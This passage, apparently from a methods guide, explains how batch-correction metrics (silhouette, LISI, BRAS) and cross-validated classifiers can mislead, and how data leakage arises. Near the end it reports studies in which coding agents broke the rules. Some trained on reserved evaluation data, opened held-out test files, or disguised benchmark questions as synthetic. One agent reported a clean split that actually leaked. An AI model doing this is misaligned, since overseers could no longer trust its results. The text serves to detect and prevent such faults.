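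cell-type ASW = (ASW + 1) / 2.

A rescaled score of 0.5 corresponds to an ASW of 0, which means that the cell types overlap, but it is easy to misread as moderate separation.

In the second version, the groups are batches and the ideal silhouette width is 0, because a cell should be as close to cells from another batch as to cells from its own. The score, called batch ASW, is the average of 1 − |s| over the cells of one type, then averaged over all types. A value of 1 is supposed to mean perfect mixing. Scoring each cell type separately keeps a batch from looking poorly mixed merely because it has more B cells than the others.

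### LISI

The local inverse Simpson's index depends only on a cell's near neighbours. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of those neighbours that belong to each group, then

LISI = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

LISI is the effective number of groups around a cell. It is 1 if all the neighbours belong to one group, and 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4 if they are spread evenly over four groups. Uneven shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1.9.

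The usual calculation takes each cell's 90 nearest neighbours and gives closer ones more weight, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. The program adjusts the curve's width for each cell to reach a chosen perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that effectively count. Luecken and colleagues set the perplexity to 30, a third of the number of neighbours.

With batch labels the score is called iLISI, and high values are good. With cell-type labels it is called cLISI, and values near 1 are good. To make both run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), researchers rescale a value x as

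iLISI: (x − 1) / (B − 1)  and  cLISI: (C − x) / (C − 1),

where B is the number of batches and C the number of cell types.

### The nearest-cluster problem

Suppose the blood-cell script mixes the two samples from each site but leaves the two sites separated. A monocyte's mean distance is 1 to the other monocytes in its own sample, 1 to those in the other sample from its site, and 10 to those in each sample from the other site. The calculation of b uses only the nearest other sample, which is the one from the same site, so the distance of 10 is ignored. Both a and b are therefore 1, s is 0, and the batch score is a perfect 1.

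If b is instead the average over all three other samples, it is (1 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 7, so s is 6/7 and the score falls to 0.14. The problem also shows up in LISI. The cell's neighbours are split evenly between two samples, so LISI is 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2 out of a possible 4, or 0.33 after rescaling.

The table compares this embedding with three others. In the third row, 40% of a cell's neighbours are assumed to come from its own sample and 20% from each of the others.

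| Embedding | Mean distance to own, sister and other-site samples | Batch ASW | Same score, averaging over all other samples | Rescaled iLISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1, 3, 10 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Mixed within sites only | 1, 1, 10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Nearly mixed everywhere | 1, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mixed everywhere | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Batch ASW ranks the second embedding above the third, although the third is far better. Averaging over all the samples corrects the order, but the score barely changes between the first two rows because the distance of 10 dominates the average. LISI does reflect the improvement between those two rows, but it would stay the same if the sites moved from 10 apart to 100 apart, since the cell's neighbours would be the same.

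### How the scores rank real embeddings

Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, named this the nearest-cluster issue and showed that it affects real studies. They found 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals that had used silhouette scores to judge the removal of batch effects, but statisticians had developed the silhouette to judge groups that an algorithm had found in a single dataset.

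Rautenstrauch and Ohler first used artificial two-dimensional points. Silhouette width gives higher scores to compact, round groups, so it scored embeddings differently even when they were equally good biologically. It also gave identical scores to very different embeddings when a batch effect had stretched the groups into odd shapes. Batch ASW could reach its maximum even when groups of similar samples lay apart from one another.

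They then compared embeddings of three real datasets with no correction, a mild correction and a full correction. For the mild correction, they only chose genes that vary within many batches.

| Dataset | Batch ASW | Cell-type ASW |
|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow: 24,704 cells, four samples from two sites | Wrong order, with higher scores for some embeddings with stronger batch effects | Almost the same for no correction and mild correction |
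| Healthy lung: 584,944 cells from 14 datasets | Right order, but small differences | About the same for mild and full correction |
| Healthy breast: 51,367 cells processed in 16 pools | Reversed order, with the worst embedding scoring best | Right order |

The bone marrow data have the same layout as the blood-cell study, and the ranking was also wrong in the full dataset of 69,249 cells. The real data have no ground truth, so the researchers based the "right" order on how they had made the embeddings. They also simulated single-cell data with batch effects of known strength, where the order is certain.

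They propose two replacements for batch ASW. The batch-removal-adapted silhouette (BRAS) averages b over all the other batches, as in the table above. By default it uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two cells' positions as seen from the origin. CiLISI is iLISI computed separately within each cell type and rescaled. To measure the separation of cell types, they recommend clustering the cells without using the labels and comparing the clusters with the cell types, for example with the adjusted Rand index. BRAS and CiLISI both ranked all the real and simulated single-cell embeddings correctly, but their values differed noticeably for the lung data because CiLISI depends on the mix of batches right around each cell and BRAS is less sensitive to it.

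A later study, *On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data* (Luo, Germain and colleagues, 2025), supports both the criticism of silhouette width and the use of cosine distance. In a dataset recording which stretches of DNA are accessible in each cell, the cell types looked well separated in a plot, but many cells had low or negative silhouette widths. The cell types formed the arms of a star, and cells with more sequenced DNA lay further out along their arm.

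For example, suppose one T cell is at (2, 0), another is at (10, 0) and a B cell is at (0, 2). With Euclidean distance, the first T cell is 8 from the other T cell and only 2.8 from the B cell, so its silhouette width is −0.65. With cosine distance, the two T cells are 0 apart and the B cell is 1 away, so its silhouette width is 1. However, cosine distance would not detect a batch effect that only pushed cells outward along their arms.

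Practice is changing slowly. *Multitask benchmarking of single-cell multimodal omics integration methods* (2025), *SCMBench* (2026) and *Systematic benchmarking and optimal strategy selection of cross-species integration methods* (2026) all still include a batch silhouette score alongside iLISI and other scores, though their choice of metrics may predate the criticism. A language model trained on older papers may also implement the old version, so the specification should name the exact score.

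### Embeddings that have lost their biology

The easiest way to mix batches is to remove all the differences between cells. If a script returned random coordinates for all 8,000 blood cells, every neighbourhood would contain all four samples, and BRAS, batch ASW and iLISI would be near their best values. Removing real biological differences along with the batch effects is called overcorrection.

Andreatta, Hérault and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised integration of single-cell transcriptomics data*, measured the problem in simulated data. One sample contained two cell types in equal parts, a second contained only one of the types, and a third contained only the other. iLISI was about 1.75 with no batch effects and the cell types intact, and it rose to about 2.75 when the researchers removed the difference between the cell types.

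The rise follows from the formula. If the samples are equal in size, a third of the cells of each type come from the mixed sample and two thirds from a pure one. Perfect mixing within a type therefore gives a score of 1 / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1.8. When the types merge, each sample supplies a third of the neighbours and the score is 3, so a script that preserves the cell types cannot score as high as one that erases them. Andreatta and colleagues introduced CiLISI for this reason. It gave both embeddings similar scores, so it neither favours overcorrection nor detects it. The cell-type scores did detect it, because they fell sharply when the types merged.

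The same thing happens with real data. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Batch alignment of single-cell transcriptomics data using deep metric learning*, compared eleven correction methods, including their own, scDML. On lung cells from humans and mice, INSCT had the best iLISI and the lowest adjusted Rand index. On 485,193 cell nuclei from 140 heart samples, INSCT and Liger had the best mixing scores and the worst agreement with the known cell types.

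Overcorrection can also merge different states of one cell type, and cell-type labels don't reveal this. In *JOINTLY*, Møller and Madsen (2023) combined samples from two organs at a time and computed iLISI between the organs, where a high value suggests overcorrection. When they combined lung and pancreas, the widely used method Harmony merged the cells that line blood vessels in the two organs, even though those cells differed in the activity of 3,529 genes.

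In the blood-cell study, the drug's effect is a difference of this kind. The mixing score over all four samples is highest when treated and untreated monocytes are indistinguishable. This is acceptable under the specification because the script estimates treatment effects from the original counts. But a perfect score would be a problem for anyone who later searched the embedding for a cell state that the drug produces.

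The laboratory can avoid the conflict by scoring the two treated samples and the two untreated samples separately. Each pair has one sample from each site, so the score depends on whether the sites mix and not on whether the drug's effect has vanished. Scoring the pairs separately also penalizes unmixed sites more heavily. In the embedding that mixes samples only within sites, the two samples in each pair are completely separate, so the rescaled iLISI falls from 0.33 to 0. Batch ASW falls from 1 to 0.1 because the only other sample in the pair is at distance 10.

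Another test for overcorrection uses data with no batch effect. *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* (2025) reports a test of eight correction methods on cells randomly assigned to batches. A good method should leave such data almost unchanged. ComBat and Harmony came closest, while five of the others considerably altered cells' neighbours, the clusters and the genes that appeared to differ. Mixing scores could not have shown this, since randomly assigned batches are already mixed. The blood-cell laboratory could randomly split one untreated sample in half, label the halves as different sites, and count how many of each cell's nearest neighbours stay the same after correction.

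A score for overcorrection can mislead in the opposite direction. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* (2025) reports such a score for several methods, with 0 as the best value. Scanorama scored best, at 0.012, but a plot showed that it had failed to bring cells of the same type together. A script that did nothing would also do well on this score. scDML scored worst on the same test, although it had outperformed other methods in its own developers' comparison. Developers usually choose the datasets and scores they use to present a new method, so a good ranking from them is weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

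### Labels in the wrong order

If the batch labels are in a different order from the cells, an embedding can look perfectly mixed when nothing has been corrected. Lütge, Zyprych-Walczak and colleagues (2021) showed this in *CellMixS* while testing eight mixing scores. They randomly reassigned the batch labels of 0% to 100% of the cells in real data, in steps of 10%, without changing any measurement. In a dataset of four batches, the average LISI approached 4 when all the labels were reassigned.

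Lütge and colleagues took this as a sign that LISI works, since random labels are well mixed, but it can also hide a bug from someone testing a script. Suppose the blood-cell script matches the metadata to the counts by position, and the metadata rows are in random order. The correction step then finds no difference between the supposed samples and changes little. The scoring step uses the same wrong labels and reports excellent mixing. BRAS and CiLISI would do the same, and a classifier trained to predict the batch would do no better than chance, which people also read as good mixing.

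If whole samples trade labels, cells that shared a label before still share one, and only its name has changed. The mixing scores therefore stay the same, even though the drug's estimated effect may now have the wrong sign.

Cell-type scores may reveal either fault. If the cell types are in the same misordered file, they no longer match the cells, so cell-type ASW drops to about 0.5 and the adjusted Rand index to about 0. A researcher might mistake that for overcorrection. But if the script itself assigns the cell types from the counts, those labels are correct, and every score looks good.

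Scoring the uncorrected embedding as well is an easy safeguard. If its mixing score is already close to the maximum, either there was no batch effect or the labels are wrong. When the donors differ in a known way, the gene counts can show which explanation is right. For example, the gene XIST is normally active only in cells with two X chromosomes, so a sample labelled as a man's should show almost no XIST expression.

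The table sets out how the faults from the running example affect the scores, with random coordinates added as an extreme case of overcorrection.

| Fault | Mixing scores | Cell-type scores |
|---|---|---|
| Batch adjustment dropped | iLISI and BRAS are low; batch ASW can be high if samples from one site resemble each other | May hardly change |
| Metadata rows in random order | Close to perfect | Collapse, unless the script assigns cell types from the counts |
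| Whole samples trade labels | No change | Collapse, unless the script assigns cell types from the counts |
| Cells counted as replicates | No change | No change |
| Natural logarithms | No change | No change |
| Random numbers for one sample | Usually fall | Usually fall |
| Random coordinates for every cell | Close to perfect | Collapse |

Counting cells as replicates affects only the standard errors, which the embedding doesn't contain. Using natural logarithms doesn't change the scores either, even if the script also uses them for the embedding. Every distance then shrinks by the same 31%, so the ratios in the silhouette formula and the order of each cell's neighbours don't change.

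### Unequal samples and the size of the neighbourhood

LISI can be low even when samples are perfectly mixed, if their sizes are unequal. Suppose 70% of the monocytes come from one sample and 10% from each of the other three. With perfect mixing, each monocyte's neighbours come from the four samples in those proportions, so LISI is 1.9, or 0.31 after rescaling. That is lower than the 0.33 for equally sized samples that mix only within sites.

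Lütge and colleagues measured this sensitivity by removing more and more cells of one type from one batch. This left the batch effect unchanged, so a good score should have stayed the same. In data with a moderate batch effect, LISI had clearly shifted once 30% to 50% of those cells were gone. Their own score, which tests whether a cell's distances to its neighbours follow the same distribution in each batch, stayed nearly stable until none were left. Their score took more computing time and memory than LISI.

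CiLISI removes the influence of differences in cell-type composition, but Andreatta and colleagues acknowledge that it still falls short of 1 when batches contribute unequal numbers of cells. It also can't be computed for a cell type that occurs in only one batch, and their program leaves such types out. If B cells had survived in only one blood sample, one couldn't tell from the score whether the script had merged them with T cells.

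Chance lowers LISI as well, because a small neighbourhood rarely contains exactly the expected shares. If n neighbours effectively count, the sum of squared shares under perfect mixing is on average

S + (1 − S) / n,

where S is the sum for the true shares. With four equal samples, S is 0.25. At n = 30 the average sum is 0.275, so LISI comes out at about 3.6 instead of 4, or 0.88 after rescaling. At n = 10 it would be about 3.1. The same formula turns the theoretical values of 1.8 and 3 for Andreatta and colleagues' simulation into 1.75 and 2.8, close to what they observed.

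A neighbourhood can also be too large. If the study had only 60 B cells, the 90 nearest neighbours of a B cell would include at least 31 cells of other types. Its cLISI would then be worse than it should be, even if the script had separated the types well. The weighting reduces this effect.

To account for both unequal samples and chance, a tester can shuffle the sample labels within each cell type and recompute LISI with the same settings. The result is roughly the highest value possible for the data. A corrected embedding with an iLISI of 1.7 is poor if shuffled labels give 3.6, and very good if they give 1.8.

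### Where the cell-type labels come from

All the cell-type scores, and the mixing scores computed within cell types, depend on labels assigned by a person or a program. If the script labels cells by clustering the corrected embedding and then scores how well those labels separate in the same embedding, the score will almost inevitably be good, because clustering picks out groups that are already separate. Luecken and colleagues avoided this by having the cell types annotated separately in each batch before correction.

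Some correction methods take cell-type labels as input, which creates the same circularity. Andreatta and colleagues shuffled an increasing share of the labels they gave to three such methods, then scored the results with the original labels. The performance of one method, scGen, dropped sharply when only 10% or 20% of the labels were shuffled. Its high scores with perfect labels had partly come from reproducing those labels. The blood-cell specification should therefore require cell-type labels based on known marker genes in each sample's uncorrected counts, and should not allow the correction step to use these labels.

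### Combining many metrics into one score

Because mixing and separation can conflict, researchers often combine them. Luecken and colleagues compared 16 correction methods with up to 14 metrics. They first rescaled each metric so that the worst result on a dataset became 0 and the best became 1. They then averaged the metrics in each category and calculated

overall score = 0.6 × biology + 0.4 × mixing.

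The rescaling matters because raw scores have different ranges. Suppose someone skips it and uses only cell-type ASW for biology and batch ASW for mixing. An embedding of pure noise gets 0.5 for biology and 1 for mixing, so its overall score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. A decent embedding with 0.65 for biology and 0.70 for mixing scores only 0.67 overall.

Rescaling also has a drawback, because it makes each script's score depend on which other scripts are in the comparison. Suppose script A has raw scores of 0.80 for biology and 0.50 for mixing, while script B has 0.75 and 0.60. With only these two, A's rescaled scores are 1 and 0, B's are 0 and 1, and A ranks first with an overall score of 0.60 to B's 0.40. Adding a bad script C, with raw scores of 0.20 and 0.40, widens the range of biology scores so much that the rescaled difference between A and B nearly disappears. B then ranks first,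 with 0.95 to A's 0.80. Luecken and colleagues found that a different way of rescaling hardly changed their rankings, but they compared dozens of results on each dataset, not two or three.

The choice of metrics can matter more than the rescaling. Andreatta and colleagues ranked the method scANVI eighth or ninth when they used only CiLISI and cell-type ASW, and second when they used a broad panel of metrics. In Møller and Madsen's comparison of nine methods, their own method came first on batch ASW and seventh on iLISI, although both scores are supposed to measure mixing.

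Adding more metrics doesn't necessarily make an average more balanced. Zappia, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Feature selection methods affect the performance of scRNA-seq data integration and querying*, found that seven of the biology metrics were highly correlated with one another. Averaging all seven would have counted much the same information seven times, so they kept only some. They also found that graph connectivity, which Luecken and colleagues count as a mixing metric, rose and fell with the biology metrics, and they moved it to that category.

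Zappia and colleagues rescaled scores against fixed baselines, such as embeddings made from all genes, from 500 random genes, and from 200 genes whose activity hardly varies, instead of between the best and worst competitor. A method could then score above 1 if it beat every baseline or below 0 if it fell short of them all, and adding another method did not change its score.

A laboratory checking one script has little reason to combine the scores. It can set minimum scores for mixing and separation before the first run and require the script to meet both. A single overall score lets good mixing make up for lost biological separation, which an agent told to maximise that score could easily exploit.

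### Checking the code that computes the scores

A language model will probably write the scoring code as well, and published descriptions are not always correct. The formula for unweighted LISI printed in *CellMixS* does not square the shares. Shares always sum to 1, so code that followed this formula literally would return 1 for every cell in any dataset. The formula that Luecken and colleagues print for rescaling cLISI uses the number of batches instead of the number of cell types. With four batches and three completely mixed cell types, it gives 0.33 instead of 0.

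The direction of a score can also differ between studies. Luecken and colleagues treat a high batch ASW as a sign of good mixing, whereas Yu and colleagues treat a low one as good. Rescaling reverses the direction of cLISI, so that a high score means the cell types are separate instead of merged.

Two programs can compute different quantities under the name LISI. Luecken and colleagues use distances in the embedding itself. *Online single-cell data integration through projecting heterogeneous datasets* describes computing LISI from UMAP coordinates, which are made for plotting cells in two dimensions and can distort distances. *Guided construction of single cell reference for human and mouse lung* also uses UMAP coordinates, but calculates LISI for one cell type at a time and divides it by the number of batches. With four batches, this division gives complete separation a score of 0.25 instead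 of 0, and the embedding that mixes samples only within sites a score of 0.5 instead of 0.33.

The median LISI, which Luecken and colleagues report, can also hide a cell type that has not mixed. A quarter of the blood cells are monocytes, so if T cells and B cells mixed perfectly and monocytes not at all, the median would still indicate perfect mixing. Reporting the score for each cell type and sample avoids this.

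Before relying on a score, the tester should also check whether it responds to differences in quality. Zappia and colleagues did this by computing each candidate metric on embeddings made from random gene sets of different sizes. Batch ASW barely varied, so they dropped it. Mixing scores were highest for the smallest gene sets, which tended to produce a single noisy mass of cells.

The scoring code also needs a test on synthetic data. The test can use four samples of a few hundred points each, two from each of two sites. Samples from the same site are drawn from the same cloud, and the two clouds are far apart. Unrescaled iLISI should be just under 2, and batch ASW should be close to 1. BRAS with Euclidean distance should be well below 0.5, and a value near 1 would mean that the code still uses only the nearest sample. Renaming the samples should leave every score unchanged. Shuffling the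 sample labels across all the points should raise iLISI to about 3.6.

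## Using cross-validated classifier accuracy as a check

Another way to score the blood-cell embedding is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. If the script has kept the biology and removed the batch effects, a classifier should be able to predict a cell's type from its position in the embedding, but not the cell's batch. Any fault that inflates accuracy therefore makes a script look better on cell types and worse on batches.

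A classifier can find batch effects that barely change silhouette width or LISI. Suppose an embedding has 50 independent dimensions and two batches differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each. Cells are only about 1% closer to their own batch than to the other, and the average silhouette width is about 0.01, which looks like perfect mixing. A classifier that combines the 50 small differences can identify a cell's batch 76% of the time.

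### How cross-validation works

Scoring a classifier on the cells that trained it is useless. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each cell the label of the closest training cell, would score 100% even on random labels, because the closest training cell is the cell itself. In k-fold cross-validation, the tester scores only cells that the classifier has not seen:

1. Divide the cells at random into k equal groups, called folds. Five and ten are common choices.
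2. Train the classifier on all the folds except one.
3. Predict the labels of the cells in the remaining fold.
4. Repeat until each fold has been left out once, then compare all the predictions with the true labels.

With five folds and 8,000 blood cells, each round trains on 6,400 cells and predicts the other 1,600.

Random folds work for checking whether a classifier can predict the batch, because any trace of the batch counts against the script. They are a poor choice for cell types because, if the two sites form separate clouds, a classifier trained on cells from both can learn where each site's monocytes lie and score nearly 100% without any batch correction. Training on one site and predicting cell types at the other tests whether monocytes from both sites lie in the same place.

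### Three misleading accuracies

If 90% of the cells are T cells, a program that always answers "T cell" is right 90% of the time, so a classifier with 91% accuracy is only slightly better. That 90% is the majority-class baseline, the share of cells with the most common label.

Balanced accuracy gives rare types the same weight as common ones. The tester computes the share of correct predictions for each class, then averages the shares. If the other 10% are half B cells and half monocytes, the constant answer has a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0% + 0%) / 3 = 33%. With C classes, any constant answer scores 1/C. If the script instead keeps T cells apart but merges B cells with monocytes, so that half of each are misclassified, ordinary accuracy is 95% and balanced accuracy is (100% + 50% + 50%) / 3 = 67%.

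In the second example, the four blood samples come from two sites. If the sites remain separate but the samples within each site are indistinguishable, a classifier always identifies the right site but has to guess between its two samples. Its accuracy is 50%, which is twice the chance level of 25% but could be mistaken for chance.

A correct script can also produce 50%. If the sites mix perfectly and the drug has a strong effect, the classifier can separate treated from untreated samples but not the two samples within each group. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the classifier mistakes one sample for another, distinguishes the two cases. The tester can also have the classifier predict the site separately among treated and untreated cells. The chance level is then 50%, and the drug's effect can't help the classifier.

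In the third example, two batches have 1,000 cells each. T cells make up 80% of batch 1 and 20% of batch 2, and the rest are B cells. Even after perfect correction, a classifier can assign every T cell to batch 1 and every B cell to batch 2. This is correct for 800 cells in each batch, so accuracy is 80%, and balanced accuracy is the same because the batches are equal in size. A tester who expected 50% would blame the script, and an agent told to lower the score could only do so by merging the cell types.

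Predicting the batch within one cell type solves this problem. Among the T cells, 800 come from batch 1 and 200 from batch 2, so the majority-class baseline is 80%. If the correction is perfect, however, balanced accuracy is 50%.

### The permutation test

Accuracy varies by chance, so the tester also needs to know how high it could be if the data contained no information about the labels. In a permutation test, the tester shuffles the labels, repeats the cross-validation and records the accuracy. After B shuffles,

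p = (1 + b) / (1 + B),

where b is the number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the original labels. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.002.

With many cells, even a small batch effect can give a small p-value. For 8,000 cells from two equal batches, the accuracy varies by chance by only about 0.6 percentage points, so a classifier with 52% accuracy would be significantly better than chance. The tester should therefore set the highest acceptable accuracy in advance, as with any other tolerance.

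Shuffling can also be too coarse to produce a small p-value. If someone predicts treatment in the blood-cell study and shuffles whole samples within each site, only four arrangements are possible. One of them swaps the treated and untreated labels at both sites and gives the same accuracy as the original, so the p-value can't be below 2/4, however well the classifier does.

### Selecting genes before making the folds

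Leakage happens when information from the scored data reaches the fitting step. In generated code, one misplaced line may cause it, such as a line that selects the most informative genes before the data is split into folds.

A standard textbook demonstration uses 50 samples in two equal classes, each with 5,000 measurements of pure noise, so no classifier can have a true error rate below 50%. A faulty procedure chooses the 100 measurements that correlate best with the class across all 50 samples, then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier on those 100. Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validated error was 3%.

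The error is so low because, with 50 samples, about 100 of 5,000 noise measurements will have a correlation above 0.29 with the class by chance. The left-out samples were used in choosing these measurements, so the chance correlation holds in them too, averaging about 0.28 in a left-out group of ten. When measurements were chosen using only the training samples, the average correlation in the left-out group was about zero.

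Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed the same thing with real measurements. They took 2,000 genes from 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissues and shuffled the labels 20 times. When they selected genes outside the cross-validation, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the selection in every fold, the error was between 40% and 45%, which is worse than the 35% error of the majority-class baseline, always answering "tumour".

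With the true labels, the bias was smaller but still large enough to mislead. Selecting three genes outside the cross-validation gave an estimated error of 6.5%, while the corrected estimate was about 15% with more than seven genes.

People disagree about whether steps that don't use the labels, such as scaling each gene to the same spread, can safely come before the split into folds. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes a textbook's claim that researchers can safely screen for the most variable measurements before making the folds. With thousands of cells in random folds, leaving out a fifth of them hardly changes a gene's average, so the leak is probably small. It can matter more with few samples. If the tester holds out one of four equal-sized samples, that sample has contributed a quarter of the average used to scale it. Refitting every step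 using only the training data in each fold prevents the leak.

Fitting the batch correction on all 8,000 cells can be acceptable for the embedding check, because the tester is scoring the embedding of those particular cells. It is a mistake if somebody uses the score to predict performance on new donors, or if the correction used the labels that the classifier predicts.

### One donor in several folds, and duplicates

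Cells from one donor resemble each other, and random folds can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier can then learn the patterns of donors 1 and 3, who received the drug, and label their test cells correctly even if the drug did nothing. Accuracy can support a claim about treatment only if the folds keep all cells from a donor together.

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes an R package for preventing and detecting leakage, reports a similar effect in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. The classifiers predicted three-year survival from gene activity. They were scored by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. With the same data and type of classifier, AUC was 0.717 using random folds and 0.682 when one whole study was held out at a time.

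Duplicates have a stronger effect on accuracy. Suppose a script reads a file twice, so every cell appears twice, and the embedding contains no information about two equally common labels. In five-fold cross-validation, a cell's copy is in the training data about 80% of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier then uses the copy's label, which is correct, and otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

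Exact copies are easy to find, but what counts as a near-copy depends on a threshold. Korkmaz counted 21,435 pairs of very similar samples on opposite sides of a split, even with whole studies held out. That is about 21 pairs per sample, so most are probably similar tumours rather than duplicates. Counting the true duplicates would require checking patient identifiers.

### Circular use of labels

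A batch correction that uses cell-type labels can inflate classifier accuracy, just as it can inflate the cell-type scores. In an extreme example, each cell has a random position on a line, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is labelled A or B at random with equal probability. The correction then moves each A cell halfway towards −1 and each B cell halfway towards +1. The two groups now have means of −0.5 and +0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5. A classifier that splits the line at zero is right 84% of the time, although the labels are unrelated to the cells' original positions.

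Cross-validating the classifier doesn't help, because the correction has already used the labels of the held-out cells. Korkmaz demonstrates this with simulated patients with three measurements each. With uninformative predictors, the AUC was 0.54. Adding each patient's average outcome as a predictor raised it to 0.92, even though all of a patient's measurements were kept in the same fold.

The score is valid only if the tester hides the labels of the left-out cells from both the correction and the classifier. If the correction method can't process unlabelled cells, its cell-type accuracy is not evidence that it preserved the biology. Similarly, if the script sets the correction to preserve the difference between treated and untreated cells, accuracy in predicting treatment afterwards is not evidence that the correction preserved the biology.

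### Leakage before and after coding agents

Leakage was common long before agents wrote code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The survey's 2022 preprint lists one review that found pitfalls in all 62 radiology papers it covered and another that found them in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers. By May 2024, the running list on the project's website had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't show how common leakage is overall, since the survey collected reviews that had found problems.

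Language models may have learned some of these habits from people. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that two systems for writing machine-learning code, AIDE and CatDB, tend to reproduce leakage found in code from Kaggle, a website for prediction contests. *MLE-STAR* (2025) reports that generated scripts used test data while preparing training data, and adds a separate checker to its agent.

Some current models also leak when the request is incomplete. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, asked agents to choose the inputs for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The simulated data included each patient's length of stay, which nobody knows at admission. When asked only to maximise AUC, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose such inputs in all ten runs. When told to predict at admission and use no later information, neither model chose them in any of ten runs. Claude Fable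 5.1, tested in a chat run, leaked in neither condition.

Ten runs without leakage are compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%. An instruction also doesn't work for every model, since the older DeepSeek V3 leaked in nine of ten runs despite it. But much of the fault lies in the specification, since a simple selection procedure with no language model chose the same forbidden inputs because they improved the score it had to maximise.

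Leakage was hard to detect from AUC alone. In records of 430,731 real hospital admissions, leaking inputs raised AUC by only 0.07, but they raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to how well a model finds rare cases, by 0.38. Searching for suspicious column names was also unreliable. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns harmless-sounding names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay, a search using a list of forbidden names went from detecting the leak in all ten runs to detecting it in none. A check that traced each column to its source still caught every case.

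Leakage can be especially damaging when a researcher keeps the best of several attempts. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents work on improving a flight-delay model in 312 runs. Five runs trained on the labelled evaluation file, although the written rules reserved it for scoring. Another five computed features from the batch of flights they were predicting. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, and excluding all ten lowered the best AUC from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

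The scores came from a million flights that no agent had seen, so the runs that trained on the evaluation file may really have predicted better because they had more data. They still broke the rules, and in a study that used the evaluation file to report accuracy, the result would have been worthless. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggest testing for the other fault by changing the other rows in a batch and checking whether the prediction for one row changes.

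Their own task contained a leak too. The agents' instructions described the departure time as scheduled, but the column held the actual departure time. This doesn't affect comparisons between runs, but it means the AUCs don't measure how well anyone could predict delays in advance. Checking the agents' code against the instructions would not have revealed the leak.

Written rules and reports offer limited protection against leakage between training and test data. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a research program built from language models that learned to tell whether two concert recordings were of the same song. The program had an instruction to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But it had divided pairs of recordings at random, so the same concert performance could appear in both a training pair and a test pair. Correcting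 the split lowered the program's reported performance. In a second attempt, the program opened 22 of the 25 recordings that Meiklejohn had reserved for a final test.

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents train language models. An audit by another language model flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Most often, agents had trained models on a benchmark's evaluation data, and some had disguised its questions as "synthetic" examples.

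None of these sources gives a leakage rate for ordinary research code, but they suggest where to look for it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a language model used to judge whether AI-run research contained leakage scored 45.5% when given only the finished paper and 80.0% when also given the logs and code. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a tool that detects three types of leakage from the code alone with 92.9% accuracy, but argues for software that blocks leakage when the code runs. For the blood-cell study, a few lines of code could stop the program if a donor or cell identifier appears on both sides of a split that should keep it on one side.

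### What a permutation test can reveal about leakage

Whether shuffling reveals leakage depends on what the tester shuffles and when. In the noise demonstration, shuffling the labels after choosing the 100 measurements would give an accuracy of about 50%, so the original 97% would look highly significant. Shuffling first and then choosing the measurements again would give about 97% every time, which would expose the fault.

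The table covers the other faults by the same reasoning, for the case of two equally common labels and no real signal. The last row uses the synthetic design with ten samples, in which four of the five treated samples and one of the five untreated samples come from site B.

| Fault | Accuracy | Shuffling that makes it look like a real signal | Shuffling that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes chosen using all samples | 97% | Labels, after the choice | Labels, before repeating the choice |
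| Correction pulls cells towards their labels | 84% | Labels, after the correction | Labels, before repeating the correction |
| Cells from one donor in several folds | Up to 100% | Labels of single cells | Labels of whole donors |
| Every cell present twice | 90% | Labels of single rows | Labels of pairs of copies |
| Treatment unevenly divided between sites | 80% | Labels of all samples | Labels of samples within each site |

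A shuffle exposes a fault if the shuffled data still produce an inflated accuracy, so the tester should check the average accuracy after shuffling as well as the p-value. If that average is well above the baseline, something other than the labels' real connection to the data is producing the score.

In Korkmaz's cancer example, the p-value alone did not distinguish a careful workflow from one with deliberately leaking features. The AUCs of the four workflows ranged from 0.610 for the careful one to 0.810 for the leaking one, but all four had a p-value of 0.002, the minimum for 500 shuffles. The test compared finished predictions with shuffled labels, so the AUC after shuffling was centred near 0.5 in each case.

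This shortcut also gives slightly too many false positives. In Korkmaz's simulations without signal or leakage, 6% to 10.5% of results were significant, depending on the number of predictors, when only 5% should have been. Refitting the model after each shuffle should correct this, but it would have increased the running time about a hundredfold. With a real signal and no leakage, the test was correctly significant 84% of the time, so a significant result can't distinguish a real signal from a leak.

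A permutation test also can't detect an error in the meaning of a label. If the script swaps "treated" and "untreated" throughout, the accuracy and the p-value stay the same.

### Sound scores from faulty code

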